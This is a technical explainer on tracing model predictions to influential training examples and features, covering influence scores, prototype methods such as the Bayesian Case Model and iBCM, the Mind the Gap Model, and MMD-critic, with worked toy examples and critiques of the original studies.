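# Tracing a model's predictions to influential features and training examples

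## What it means to trace a prediction to data

Tracing a prediction to data means working out which parts of a model's input, and which of its training examples, account for its output. The practice is older than modern neural networks. Statisticians fitting a line to a small table of measurements would drop one measurement, refit the line and see how far it moved. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2022) traces this procedure back to Cook and Weisberg, who called it "case deletion diagnostics" in 1982.

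A large neural network can have billions of adjustable numbers and a training set that nobody has read in full. Refitting it once for every example is impractical, so most current methods estimate what refitting would show. People use these estimates to debug wrong predictions, find mislabelled data, check whether a model has memorised private or copyrighted text, or decide what to pay the people who supplied the data. The problem is far from settled for language models, and Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) call it "a fundamental open problem" in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*.

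### A classifier for sheep and cows

Bacha and George (2025), in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, trained a network to classify photographs as "sheep" or "cow". They deliberately introduced a flaw by adding a red square to the bottom right corner of the training photographs that contained sheep, but not to any test photographs. The network soon came to rely on the square and often classified sheep without one as cows.

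Each training photograph, together with its correct answer, is a training example, written $z = (x, y)$. Here $x$ is the image and $y$ is the label, "sheep" or "cow". A feature is one measurable part of $x$, such as a pixel or a patch of pixels. The model turns $x$ into a probability for each label, and its parameters, written $\theta$, are the adjustable numbers that fix how it does so. The loss $L(z, \theta)$ measures how badly the model does on one example. For classifiers the usual choice is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability that the model gives to the correct label: a probability of 0.9 costs about 0.11, and a probability of 0.2 costs about 1.61. Training is a search for the parameters with the lowest average loss over the $n$ training examples:

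$$\hat{\theta} = \arg\min_{\theta} \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} L(z_i, \theta)$$

The search uses the gradient of the loss, a list with one number per parameter, each giving the rate at which the loss rises as that parameter increases. The training algorithm adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, then repeats this many times with other examples.

Reducing each photograph to two features is enough to show the arithmetic. Let $x_1$ be 1 if the animal looks woolly and $x_2$ be 1 if there is a red square in the corner, and 0 otherwise. The probability of "sheep" is $\sigma(\theta_1 x_1 + \theta_2 x_2)$, where $\sigma(s) = 1/(1+e^{-s})$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Both parameters start at zero, so the probability is initially 0.5 for every photograph. The training set contains one sheep with a square, $(1, 1)$, and one shaggy Highland cow without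 a square, $(1, 0)$. Training takes one step of size 1 on each.

The step on the sheep raises both parameters to 0.5. Wool and the red square get the same credit because both were present. The step on the cow then lowers the wool parameter to −0.12 and leaves the square's parameter unchanged, because the cow had no square. The query is the input and output that somebody wants explained. Here the input is a woolly sheep with no square, and the model gives "sheep" a probability of 0.47, so it answers "cow".

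To learn what either training example did, one can retrain, which means starting again from the same initial parameters with a changed training set.

| Training run | $\theta_1$ (wool) | $\theta_2$ (square) | Probability of "sheep" for the query | Loss on the query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sheep, then cow | −0.12 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.756 |
| Sheep only | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.474 |
| Cow only | −0.50 | 0.00 | 0.38 | 0.974 |
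| Cow, then sheep | 0.12 | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.634 |

The model gets the query right without the cow, but also with both examples present if the cow comes first. One pass over two examples exaggerates the effect of order, but the problem also occurs in large networks. Hammoudeh and Lowd warn that even the random seed, which sets the starting parameters and the order of the examples, can significantly change an example's influence. More broadly, Ghorbani and Zou (2019) point out in *What is your data worth?* that a training example's value depends on the learning algorithm, the measure of performance and the rest of the training data. A photograph's influence is therefore defined only once all of these are specified.

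### Four questions

People who want to "understand the data" behind a model may be asking any of four questions, and a good answer to one can be useless for another.

They may only want to know what the dataset is like. In the slides for Kim, Khanna and Koyejo (2016), *Examples are not Enough, Learn to Criticize!*, the viewer has just received a billion images and needs a description of them. The slides propose a small set of real examples, made up of prototypes and criticisms. Each prototype represents a group of similar examples, and criticisms come from the regions that the prototypes represent badly. Been Kim's earlier Bayesian Case Model also identifies the features that matter for each prototype's group. For the sheep and cows, the prototypes might be a white sheep in a field and a brown cow by a fence, and a criticism might be a black sheep indoors. This doesn't have to involve a prediction,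 or even a trained model. *Natural Example-Based Explainability* (Poché, Hervier and Bakkay, 2023) notes that most methods select prototypes without relying on the model, although some classifiers use prototypes to decide. Still, a person who looked at a few sheep prototypes from Bacha and George's training set would probably notice the red squares.

Feature attribution scores each pixel or word of an input by how much it drove a particular output. For images, the scores usually appear as a heat map. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, place feature attribution at test time, with the model's parameters fixed and the training set not used. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that most such methods compute associations relative to a chosen reference, such as a grey image in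 place of the photograph. Inferring from the scores what would happen if someone changed the feature in the world requires assumptions that researchers rarely state and that rarely hold. A heat map also covers only what is in the query. Bacha and George ran a standard heat-map method on a photograph of a sheep that had been misclassified because the photograph lacked a red square, and the map highlighted mainly the sheep.

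Finding the square requires looking at the training data. Training data attribution scores training examples by their effect on the model's behaviour on the query and returns them as a ranked list. In Bacha and George's test, photographs of sheep with the red square were at the top of the list. This is a strong hint, but the list ranks whole photographs, so it does not separate the effect of the animal from that of the grass or the square.

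Training feature attribution traces a prediction to parts of the training examples. Its output is again a heat map, but drawn on a training photograph and specific to one query. In this case, it highlighted the square. Zhang, Han and colleagues also describe attribution to a model's internal components, such as single neurons or layers, which belongs to the separate field of mechanistic interpretability.

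### Resemblance and influence

A training example's influence on a prediction is the difference between the model's answer when trained with the example and its answer when trained without it. Similarity measures only how close the example is to the query. Showing a user the most similar training examples is easy and persuasive, but it doesn't show which examples changed the model's answer.

Training examples that influence a prediction often resemble the input, so resemblance is a reasonable first guess at influence. *Datamodels* (2022) fits a linear formula that predicts a model's output on one image from which images were in the model's training set. The training images with the largest weights in that formula looked like the image in question, closely enough that the method can find test images with near-duplicates in the training set.

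However, it fails in several ways. First, someone has to choose the distance. Poché and colleagues observe that a distance between raw pixels describes the data and reveals little about the model. Many methods therefore measure distance inside the network instead. Even then, the viewer can misread the match. Shown two objects that are both red and round, a person may credit the colour when the model used the shape.

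A training example that closely resembles the test example can also make the prediction worse. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, trained a simple classifier to tell handwritten 1s from handwritten 7s, and found training 7s that made it less confident that a test 7 was a 7. Plain similarity counted every training 7 as helpful. Influence in such a classifier also depends on how badly the model fits the training example and how strongly the other examples resist the change that example would make to the model, neither of which similarity measures. Conversely, an example with a different label can help. *Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples* (2021) gives the case of a cat detector, which needs pictures of other things for contrast.

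Duplicates show most clearly that a training example can help decide a prediction even though removing it would not change that prediction. A nearest-neighbour classifier stores its training examples and gives each query the label of the closest one. Suppose the closest photograph to the query shows a sheep and the next closest shows a cow. Deleting the sheep photograph changes the answer to "cow", so the prediction depended on that photograph. But if the dataset holds two copies of the sheep photograph, deleting either one changes nothing, because the other gives the same answer. The leave-one-out effect, the change after removing one example and retraining, is therefore zero for both copies, even though they resemble the query more than anything else in the dataset and together decide the answer. *Efficient Banzhaf-Based Data Valuation for k-Nearest Neighbors Classification* (Zhang, Oettershagen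 and colleagues, 2026) shows this on a small dataset with a classifier that takes a vote among five neighbours. Three training points had non-zero leave-one-out values before the researchers copied every point once, and none did afterwards.

Neural networks show a weaker form of this effect. In *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity*, Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2025) trained 1,000 versions of a language model with 1.3 billion parameters, each on a random selection of roughly half of 1,500 question-and-answer records. Most records were unique, but 100 had four near-copies that differed by one token (a word or piece of a word) in the answer. The researchers measured how much including a record in training lowered the model's loss on that record. The average reduction was 1.410 for unique records and 0.495 for those with near-copies. Yet the models reproduced the answers of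 the records with near-copies far more closely, scoring an average of 0.363 against 0.070 on BLEU, a measure of overlap between texts that runs from 0 to 1. Measuring memorisation by removing single records would therefore have ranked the two groups in the wrong order.

A score near zero therefore means that the model would have behaved much the same without that one example. Its content may still have mattered a great deal, and testing this requires removing all the copies together. A good prototype may well have little influence on any particular prediction, because it is typical and the dataset probably holds many others like it.

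### The sign of an influence score

An influence score estimates a training example's effect on the query's loss. If $\hat{\theta}_{-i}$ stands for the parameters after retraining without example $z_i$, and $z_q$ for the query with the label of interest, the exact quantity is

$$I(z_i, z_q) = L(z_q, \hat{\theta}_{-i}) - L(z_q, \hat{\theta})$$

that is, the loss without the example minus the loss with it. A positive score means that the example lowered the loss and so helped. A negative score means that it raised the loss. Hammoudeh and Lowd call the helpful examples proponents and the harmful ones opponents. In the toy classifier above, the training sheep scores 0.974 − 0.756 = +0.218 and the Highland cow scores 0.474 − 0.756 = −0.282.

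Papers differ on the sign of influence scores. Koh and Liang's basic score is the change in the query's loss as the training example gains weight, so a positive score marks a harmful example. Meeus and colleagues reversed the sign of an earlier definition so that a positive score marks a helpful example, and the following sections use the same convention.

An example's score also depends on which label is used to compute the loss. When the model is wrong, that label can be either the correct one or the model's own prediction. *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020) uses the model's prediction, so a positive score marks an example whose removal would lower the model's confidence in what it predicted, right or wrong. The Highland cow scores −0.282 against the correct label, "sheep", and +0.340 against the model's answer, "cow". Both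 scores are correct, so someone looking for the cause of an error needs to know which label the software uses.

### From a wrong prediction to a repair

Someone who faces a wrong prediction can start by looking at prototypes and criticisms for the classes involved, which takes the least effort and may reveal a fault as crude as a red square. Feature attribution on the query can then show whether the model used the animal or the background. If the heat map looks sensible and the answer is still wrong, the cause probably lies in training. In that case, one can score the training examples against the correct label and read both ends of the list. The most negative examples pushed the model towards the error, and the most positive ones show what it relies on to get such cases right. Before dismissing examples with low scores, it helps to search for near-copies of the top examples. It also helps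 to run a second kind of method, because *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that one kind alone may give an incomplete view. Training feature attribution can then narrow a suspicious photograph down to a region. These steps suggest a cause, which can be tested by removing or masking the suspected data, retraining, and comparing the result with that of removing the same amount of data at random. If only the targeted change alters the prediction, the repair may be to correct labels, delete examples or, when the model has learned a shortcut like the red square, collect photographs in which the shortcut and the label do not occur together.

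## Prototypes and important features in Kim and colleagues' work of 2014 and 2015

In writing about explanation by example, "Kim et al. 2015" can mean any of three works that Been Kim led around the end of her doctorate at MIT. The most likely is *The Bayesian Case Model* (BCM; Kim, Rudin and Shah, 2014), presented at the machine-learning conference NIPS (now NeurIPS). Its full text reached the preprint server arXiv only in March 2015, so a citation may carry either year. A month later, *iBCM* (Kim, Glassman and colleagues, 2015) added a way for users to correct the model's output. *Mind the Gap* (Kim, Shah and Doshi-Velez, 2015), presented at NIPS 2015, describes a separate model that looks for the features that set groups apart. None of these works includes criticisms, which Kim, Khanna and Koyejo added to prototypes in 2016.

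All three models group examples without using labels. They are designed to show what a dataset is like by describing the groups briefly enough for a person to understand.

### From old cases to prototypes

BCM builds on case-based reasoning, an old approach in artificial intelligence that handles a new problem by finding a similar one with a known solution. Kim and colleagues chose it because people seem to think this way. They cite studies of experienced fire officers, who match a new situation to a typical case and do what usually works there. But older case-based systems needed a solution for every stored case and could not discover groups in unlabelled data. BCM is an attempt to learn from the data which cases are worth showing.

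A whole case usually contains more information than is needed. Kim and colleagues give the example of someone looking for good horror films, who can learn from a viewer with the same taste in horror even if they disagree about cartoons. BCM therefore pairs each group's prototype with a subspace, the set of features that matter when comparing cases with the prototype. In a set of recipes, the model selected "Generic chili recipe" as the prototype of one group, with beer, chili powder and tomato as its subspace. The prototype recipe also includes onion, oil and salt, but these are outside the subspace.

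### How the Bayesian Case Model works

BCM is a generative model, so it specifies a series of random draws that could have produced the data. Fitting the model means inferring those draws from the data.

Suppose there are $N$ examples with $P$ features each, and each feature takes one of a few discrete values. The user fixes the number of groups, $S$, in advance. Each example $i$ has its own mixing proportions $\pi_i$ over the groups, and each of its features $j$ draws a group $z_{ij}$ from those proportions, so one viewer's film profile can take its horror films from one group and its action films from another. The setting $\alpha$ controls the amount of mixing. Kim and colleagues kept it so low in their tests that nearly every example belonged to just one group.

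An ordinary mixture model would describe a group only by the probability of each value of each feature. BCM makes those probabilities depend on a prototype, through three further draws for each group $s$:

- The prototype $p_s$ is one of the $N$ examples, all equally likely beforehand.
- The subspace indicator $\omega_{sj}$ is 1 if feature $j$ is important to the group and 0 if it is not. Each feature has probability $q$ of being important.
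- The probabilities of the feature's values, $\phi_{sj}$, come from a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over lists of probabilities. It takes one weight for each possible value $v$.

The weights are

$$g_{sj}(v) = \lambda\,\bigl(1 + c \cdot \mathbf{1}[\omega_{sj} = 1 \text{ and } p_{sj} = v]\bigr)$$

where the bracketed term is 1 if both conditions hold and 0 otherwise. The prototype's own value on an important feature therefore has weight $\lambda(1+c)$, and everything else has weight $\lambda$. To get the expected probability of a value, one divides its weight by the sum of the weights.

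In this example, the feature "colour" has three possible values, the prototype is blue, and $\lambda = 1$ and $c = 50$, the settings Kim and colleagues used in their tests.

| Colour | Weight if colour is important | Expected probability | Weight if it is not | Expected probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue (the prototype's value) | 51 | 51/53 ≈ 0.962 | 1 | 1/3 |
| Red | 1 | 1/53 ≈ 0.019 | 1 | 1/3 |
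| Yellow | 1 | 1/53 ≈ 0.019 | 1 | 1/3 |

If colour is important, members of the group nearly always share the prototype's colour. Otherwise their colour doesn't depend on the prototype. The constant $\lambda$ cancels out of these averages but controls how closely each group follows them. When $\lambda$ is small, a group can differ greatly from the averages. Anyone implementing the model should follow the formula and not the surrounding prose, which gives the larger weight as $\lambda + c$. The two agree only when $\lambda = 1$. An earlier version of the work, *Latent Case Model* (Kim, Rudin and Shah, 2014), used $\lambda = 2$, for which the formula gives 102 and the prose 52.

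To fit the model, Kim and colleagues used Gibbs sampling. The sampler starts from a random guess at every unknown quantity, then redraws each one in turn given the current values of the others, and repeats this many times (1,000 rounds in their tests). They removed $\pi$ and $\phi$ by averaging over all their possible values, which leaves only the group assignments, the subspaces and the prototypes to redraw. The probability of assigning feature $j$ of example $i$ to group $s$ is

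$$P(z_{ij} = s) \propto \left(\frac{\alpha}{S} + n_{is}\right) \times \frac{g_{sj}(x_{ij}) + n_{sj}(x_{ij})}{\sum_v \bigl[g_{sj}(v) + n_{sj}(v)\bigr]}$$

Here $n_{is}$ counts the example's other features that are currently in group $s$, and $n_{sj}(v)$ counts the examples in the group with value $v$ on feature $j$. The first factor keeps the features of one example together. The second favours groups where the value is already common or where an important feature of the prototype has it. (The paper prints the sum in the denominator as running over groups, but the derivation needs a sum over values.)

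The sampler determines whether a feature is important by comparing how probable the group members' values are if it is important and if it is not. Suppose all ten examples in the blue prototype's group are blue. If colour is important, the probability of this is 51/53 × 52/54 × … × 60/62, or about 0.70. If colour is not important, it is 1/3 × 2/4 × … × 10/12, or about 0.015. With $q = 0.5$, the odds are about 46 to 1 that colour belongs in the subspace. If five of the ten were blue, three red and two yellow, the odds would be about 470 to 1 against.

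This comparison involves only the group's own members, so a feature is "important" in BCM when the members match the prototype on it. A value that every group shares can count as important as easily as a distinctive one. Kim and colleagues saw something like this in images of handwritten digits. In the early rounds of sampling, the subspaces filled up with pixels near the borders, which are blank in most digits. Later rounds gave more useful subspaces. The subspace for a 7, for example, can include the empty area on the left where a 9 would have its loop.

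### Tests of the groups

Kim and colleagues compared BCM with latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), a widely used topic model that describes each group by a list of probable words. They ran both on handwritten digits and on newsgroup posts. They then trained a support vector machine, a standard classifier, to predict the true labels from the groups each model produced. BCM reached an accuracy of 0.77 with 70 images of each digit, and LDA reached 0.76 with the full set. Accuracy changed little over a reasonable range of $q$, $\lambda$ and $c$.

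The result supports the modest claim that prototypes and subspaces need not reduce accuracy compared with a similar model that lacks them. An accuracy of 77% is low for recognising digits, and the comparison included no classifier designed for the task. When Kim and colleagues left out the support vector machine and gave each digit the label of its group's prototype, about 70% of the labels were right. Some groups mixed different digits. According to the *Latent Case Model* report, 3s and 5s usually ended up in the same group because they share many pixels, although the later conference paper describes BCM as learning to separate them.

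A reviewer of *The Bayesian Case Model* asked why accuracy on the newsgroup posts kept jumping from one round to the next. Kim and colleagues replied, in a response that appears with the NeurIPS reviews, that the data may support several solutions and that the sampler moves among them. This is normal for Gibbs sampling, but it matters to someone reading the output as an explanation, because another run can return different groups with different prototypes, and a reader can't tell this from one set of prototypes.

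### The recipe study

Kim and colleagues also tested whether people could use the output. They gave 24 participants 16 recipes each, as lists of ingredients without names or instructions, and asked them to assign each recipe to one of four to six groups. For half of the recipes, participants saw the ingredients of BCM's prototype for each group. For the other half, they saw each group's top ingredients according to LDA, in a list of the same length. For example, one recipe contained peach, egg, vanilla, cream cheese and sour cream, and one of the four prototypes shown with it listed cream cheese, sour cream, egg, vanilla and pie filling.

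The participants answered 384 questions, 192 with each method. They got 85.9% right with BCM (about 165) and 71.3% right with LDA (about 137). They took about 32 seconds per question with either method, and their stated preferences did not differ significantly. People evidently did better with prototypes without noticing it, which is a reason not to judge explanations by which ones users say they like.

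The researchers designed the experiment carefully. Half the participants started with BCM and half with LDA, and the researchers reran LDA until its groups were recognisable, so that a bad run would not put it at a disadvantage. They were less careful with the significance test. The reported chi-squared value of 12.15 matches a test that treats all 384 answers as independent, although each participant gave 16 of them. The p-value of about 0.0005 is therefore only approximate, but a gap of 28 correct answers is still large.

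The study did not test the subspace. Participants saw the full list of the prototype's ingredients with none marked as important. The conference paper mentions this in passing, and the *Latent Case Model* report states it outright. The experiment compared one real recipe with a list of typical ingredients, so it could not show whether marking the important ingredients would have helped, made no difference or distracted people. Yet in their reply to the reviewers, Kim and colleagues described it as demonstrating the benefits of "the prototype and subspace representation".

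It is also unclear how much of the benefit came from BCM itself. A reviewer suggested showing the recipe with the highest probability of belonging to each LDA group. The reviewer was worried that participants had seen the names of BCM's prototypes. They had not, but the comparison would still have been valuable. If people had done equally well with LDA's recipes, the benefit would have come from showing a real example, regardless of how it was chosen. The study is decent evidence for explaining groups of recipes by example, but weaker evidence for using BCM to find the examples.

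### Letting users correct the groups

The same data can often be grouped in several equally good ways, and only the user knows which one they want. A shop might group its customers by what they buy or by where they live, and may prefer to group them by where they live because its sales staff already work by region. The interactive Bayesian Case Model (iBCM) lets users express such preferences by editing the prototypes and subspaces directly. They can make another member of a group its prototype, or mark a feature of the prototype as important or unimportant.

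With each correction, the user chooses "somewhat confident" or "very confident". If the user is very confident about a feature, iBCM fixes $\omega_{sj}$ at the user's answer. If the user is somewhat confident, iBCM raises the prior probability that the feature is important from $q_0 = 0.8$ to $\min(1, Hq_0)$, where $H$ is a constant above 1, and the data can still lead iBCM to a different answer.

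That rule leaves little room for small adjustments. With $H = 1.1$, the prior odds of importance rise from 4 to 1 to about 7 to 1, but once $H$ reaches 1.25, the probability is 1 and the data no longer affect it. Kim and colleagues do not give the value of $H$ they used. The printed formula only raises the probability, so it does not cover a user who is somewhat confident that a feature is unimportant.

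After a correction, iBCM moves every matching value into the relevant group and randomizes the remaining assignments. For example, if the user has marked yellow as important to group A, all yellow values go to group A. Gibbs sampling then restarts from these assignments, which makes it more likely to settle on a solution near the one the user had in mind. If the result still conflicts with the correction, iBCM displays a message about the conflict. If the user made the correction with low confidence, the message also suggests repeating it with high confidence.

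Kim and colleagues tried this on 24 people with simple drawings that varied in shape, pattern and, in half the tasks, colour. They built the datasets so that several groupings fitted equally well. Participants first stated how they wanted to group the drawings, then saw BCM's grouping and rated from 1 to 5 how well it matched. They corrected it until they were satisfied and rated it again. Kim and colleagues reported that the ratings improved significantly on all eight tasks (Wilcoxon signed-rank test, z between 6.08 and 6.13).

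Those values are impossible for that test with 24 participants. The signed-rank test ranks the participants' changes by size, gives each rank $r_i$ a plus or a minus according to the direction of the change, and compares the total with what chance would produce:

$$z = \frac{\sum_i \pm r_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i r_i^2}} \leq \sqrt{n}$$

For 24 pairs, z can be at most $\sqrt{24}$, or about 4.90, and it reaches that limit only if every rating rises by the same amount. A z of 6.13 would need at least 38 pairs. A caption in the same report describes four groups of four participants, which would be 16 people and lower the limit to 4. One possible explanation is that the researchers ran a rank-sum test, which treats the 24 earlier and 24 later ratings as coming from unrelated people and allows a z as high as about 6.86. Kim's doctoral thesis, *Interactive and Interpretable Machine Learning Models for Human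 Machine Collaboration* (2015), repeats the same values under the same test name.

If the explanation is a mislabelled test, the improvement is hardly in doubt, because a rank-sum z of 6.1 requires nearly all the later ratings to be higher than the earlier ones. But higher ratings were to be expected. The participants had told the software what they wanted, in datasets with two or three features, and the software follows confident corrections on features exactly, so the study mainly shows that people could use the controls.

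In a pilot closer to real use, three teachers of introductory Python wrote a grading rubric and comments for students' programs. They worked with the raw programs, with versions tidied by a tool called OverCode, and with iBCM's groups of the tidied programs. OverCode gives the same name to variables that behave alike, so that two programs do not look different only because one student wrote "total" and the other "result". The features for iBCM were the keywords and variable names in each program. The teachers reported that iBCM let them give feedback on more of the submissions, and they liked having a few prototypes to start from. However, even one program that did not fit its group confused them, and they wanted features that described the structure of the code instead of single keywords.

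Kim followed this up in her thesis with a study involving twelve teachers and 554 student solutions. The teachers had ten minutes per assignment to list the different approaches students had taken. Kim compared iBCM with a version of BCM that had a button for showing a new grouping, from a set she had prepared by restarting the sampler. The teachers preferred iBCM and felt that it helped them explore the full range of solutions. They did not clearly report seeing more types of solution with it (p = 0.35), and Kim gives no count of the approaches they listed. One teacher said of the tool without corrections, "I had fewer insights (but I was more sure of them)". These results measure how useful the teachers felt the tool was. That is a poor guide to how useful it was, since people in the recipe study did better without noticing.

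### Features that separate the groups

BCM's subspaces describe what the members of a group have in common. A doctor choosing between two diagnoses needs to know what distinguishes them, and a symptom typical of both doesn't help. The Mind the Gap Model finds these distinguishing features. It is not an extension of BCM and returns no prototypes. It works on binary data, in which each feature is either present or absent, and does two things at once while it groups the examples.

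It first reduces the number of features by joining some with "and" or "or". A combined feature such as "hat or sunglasses" is present if the example has at least one of them, while "hat and sunglasses" requires both. Each original feature can belong to only one combination. The fitting procedure starts with every feature on its own, tries mergers, and keeps those that most improve a score for how well the model accounts for the data.

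The model also marks each combined feature as important or not, according to how the probability of its presence varies across the groups of examples. If a feature has probabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1 in four groups, the gap clearly separates the groups that have it from those that do not. Probabilities of 0.1, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9 cover the same range, but the two middle groups don't clearly belong on either side. Kim and colleagues built this gap into their definition of importance. Their Mind the Gap Model draws the probabilities of an important feature from a distribution with two peaks, one low and one high, and those of an unimportant feature from a distribution with a single peak.

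Kim and colleagues illustrated the model with 400 cartoon faces divided into winter, student and vacation groups. The model picked out "hat or sunglasses" for the vacation faces, "earmuffs or scarf or smile" for the winter faces, and silly glasses and pencils for the student faces. It left out face colour, which did not distinguish the groups. It kept both hats and sunglasses, even though either would be enough to identify a vacation face, because its purpose is to give an expert every feature that separates the groups rather than the shortest possible test.

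On real data, the model condensed 147 ingredients in 56 recipes into three combined features. One, "salt or pepper or cream", was rare in punch and common in the other dishes. The model also condensed 58 diagnoses from the records of 184 patients with autism into nine combined features, several of which resembled groups of conditions reported in earlier medical research. Its groupings of the data matched known labels fairly well, as measured by mutual information. It scored 0.53 on handwritten digits, where the next best method scored 0.45, and came second on photographs of faces, with 0.59 against 0.627. Kim and colleagues had reduced every pixel to black or white to get binary data. One reviewer, in NeurIPS's reviews of *Mind the Gap*, thought this might be unfair to methods that do not need such data.

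Another reviewer complained, more seriously, that the only support for the paper's claim of interpretability was its authors' opinion that the features looked reasonable. In response, Kim and colleagues added a pilot in which three experts had to summarise parts of the autism data in two or three sentences. All three found the raw records impossible to summarise in five minutes. One preferred the Mind the Gap Model to the alternatives. Another found it easier for building a narrative but was also satisfied with k-means, a standard grouping method. The third liked its brevity but worried that "it may lose some information".

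That worry is justified, because an "or" hides which of its parts is present, and a formula can be easy to read without meaning much. In a dataset of animals, the model produced "backbone or tail or toothless", which is true of a dog because it has a backbone and of an insect because it has no teeth. Comments from three people are not enough to show whether such combinations help more than they obscure, and the pilot did not test combining features separately from searching for gaps.

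### Groups in the data and predictions by a model

All of these models explain groups they form themselves from data with discrete values. Kim and colleagues had to sort the grey levels of their digit images into seven bins before BCM could use them, and the datasets were small by later standards. In her thesis, Kim suggests future work on faster fitting methods, on adding prototypes and subspaces to other kinds of model, and on using them to debug a classifier.

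In BCM's accuracy test, a support vector machine made the predictions, using BCM's groups as its input. A prototype could show what kind of digit a group contained, but not how much weight the classifier gave that group or why it misclassified a particular image.

The same limit applies to the sheep and cows. If someone had coded the red square as a feature, BCM would very probably include it in the subspace of a group of sheep that all had one. This would be a useful warning about the data, but it would not show that the classifier relied on the square. In the toy version, reversing the order of training alone changed the answer. BCM would take the same photographs as input either way, so its prototypes and subspaces could not explain the change.

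## Criticisms, and classifiers that decide by prototypes

Prototypes show what is typical of a dataset, and people easily mistake them for the whole dataset. Someone who has seen three prototypes of white sheep in fields may assume that the dataset contains nothing else, and not understand why a classifier does poorly on a black sheep in a barn. *Examples are not enough, learn to criticize!* (Kim, Khanna and Koyejo, 2016) proposed also showing people criticisms, which are examples that cover what the prototypes miss. Its method, MMD-critic, needs only a measure of how similar two examples are, and doesn't model groups and features as the Bayesian Case Model does.

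### Prototypes that match the data

That measure is a kernel, a function $k(x, x')$ that returns the similarity of two examples. The usual choice is the Gaussian kernel, $k(x, x') = e^{-\gamma \|x - x'\|^2}$, which equals 1 for identical examples and falls towards 0 as the distance between them grows. The constant $\gamma$ controls how fast it falls.

The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) uses the kernel to measure how differently two sets of examples are distributed. For a dataset of $n$ examples and a set $S$ of $m$ prototypes,

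$$\text{MMD}^2 = \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i,j=1}^{n} k(x_i, x_j) - \frac{2}{nm}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j \in S} k(x_i, x_j) + \frac{1}{m^2}\sum_{i,j \in S} k(x_i, x_j)$$

The first term doesn't depend on the prototypes. To make the discrepancy small, MMD-critic therefore maximises the other two terms with their signs reversed:

$$J(S) = \frac{2}{nm}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j \in S} k(x_i, x_j) - \frac{1}{m^2}\sum_{i,j \in S} k(x_i, x_j)$$

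Jitkrittum (2017) calls these two terms relevancy and redundancy in slides on the method, *Examples are not Enough, Learn to Criticize!* A prototype raises the score $J$ by resembling many examples and lowers it by resembling other prototypes. Comparing every possible set would take far too long, so a greedy search adds one prototype at a time, always the one that gives the highest $J$.

Suppose there are ten points in three tight groups of six, three and one, and the kernel is 1 within a group and 0 between groups. MMD² is then the sum over groups of the squared difference between each group's share of the data and its share of the prototypes. The greedy search first picks a point from the group of six, then one from the group of three, then a second from the group of six.

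| Prototypes chosen from the groups of 6, 3 and 1 | $J$ | Witness value in the group of 6 | In the group of 3 | At the lone point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | 0.200 | −0.40 | +0.30 | +0.10 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 0.400 | +0.10 | −0.20 | +0.10 |
| 2, 1, 0 | 0.444 | −0.07 | −0.03 | +0.10 |

### Criticisms from the witness function

The last three columns give the witness function, which compares how densely the data and the prototypes cover the neighbourhood of a point:

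$$f(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} k(x, x_i) - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j \in S} k(x, x_j)$$

The function $f$ is positive where the prototypes underrepresent the data and negative where they overrepresent it. *Statistical Model Criticism using Kernel Two Sample Tests* had already used this function to find where a statistical model misrepresents its training data. In MMD-critic, the prototypes replace the model, and the criticisms are the points where $f$ is furthest from zero.

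With three prototypes, the criticism is the lone point, as one would hope. With two, it is a member of the group of three. That group makes up 30% of the data but supplies half the prototypes, so its witness value of −0.20 is the largest in magnitude. This criticism therefore comes from a group that the prototypes over-represent, and a viewer would be wrong to take it for a rare case that they had missed.

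A NIPS reviewer of *Examples are not enough, learn to criticize!* (2016) thought that the method of choosing criticisms looked like outlier detection and objected that Kim and colleagues had not compared it with any existing outlier method. The comparison would have been useful, but the two tasks differ. In a dataset of 10,000 photographs, one that resembles no other has a witness value of only 0.0001. If the prototypes neglect a tight group of 100 photographs, each photograph in the group has a value of 0.01. *Localizing Global Discrepancies* (2026) makes the same point more generally, explaining that the witness responds to a coherent difference between two distributions and that a point can be very improbable without contributing much to such a difference.

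Large witness values alone could produce a set of near-identical criticisms. With two prototypes and room for two criticisms, both would come from the group of three. MMD-critic therefore chooses the set $C$ that maximises

$$\sum_{x \in C} |f(x)| + \ln\det K_C$$

where $K_C$ is the table of similarities among the criticisms. For two criticisms with similarity $s$, the determinant is $1 - s^2$. An unrelated pair loses nothing, a pair with similarity 0.5 loses 0.29, and an identical pair loses an infinite amount, which forces the second criticism out of the group of three. No constant balances the two terms, and a loss of 0.29 already exceeds every witness value in the last two rows of the table. The later criticisms on a list may therefore be there mostly because they differ from the earlier ones.

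### What the greedy guarantee requires

Greedy search doesn't always find the best set, because an early choice can make later ones worse. A theorem from 1978 guarantees that greedy search reaches at least $1 - 1/e$, or about 63%, of the best possible score if the score is zero for the empty set, never falls when the set grows, and is submodular. Submodular means that adding an item to a set raises the score by no more than adding it to a smaller set inside that one.

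Szabó (2017), in *Examples are not enough, learn to criticize!*, sets out when the kernel is supposed to ensure this for $J$:

- No similarity is negative.
- Every example has the same positive similarity, $K^*$, to itself.
- Each example's similarities to all the others add up to less than $K^*$.
- No two different examples have a similarity above $K^*/(n^3 + 2n^2 - 2n - 3)$.

The ten points fail the third condition, because each member of the largest group has similarity 1 to five others. Their best score $J$ falls from 0.444 with three prototypes to 0.425 with four.

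The fourth condition is even stricter. It caps the similarity of any two examples at 1/1,177 for ten points and at about one in a billion for a thousand. Szabó notes that a Gaussian kernel can satisfy it if $\gamma$ is large enough, but the similarities between different examples are then close to zero. If they are all exactly zero, $J$ equals $2/n - 1/m$ for any choice of $m$ prototypes. The guarantee therefore applies only when all choices of $m$ prototypes score almost the same.

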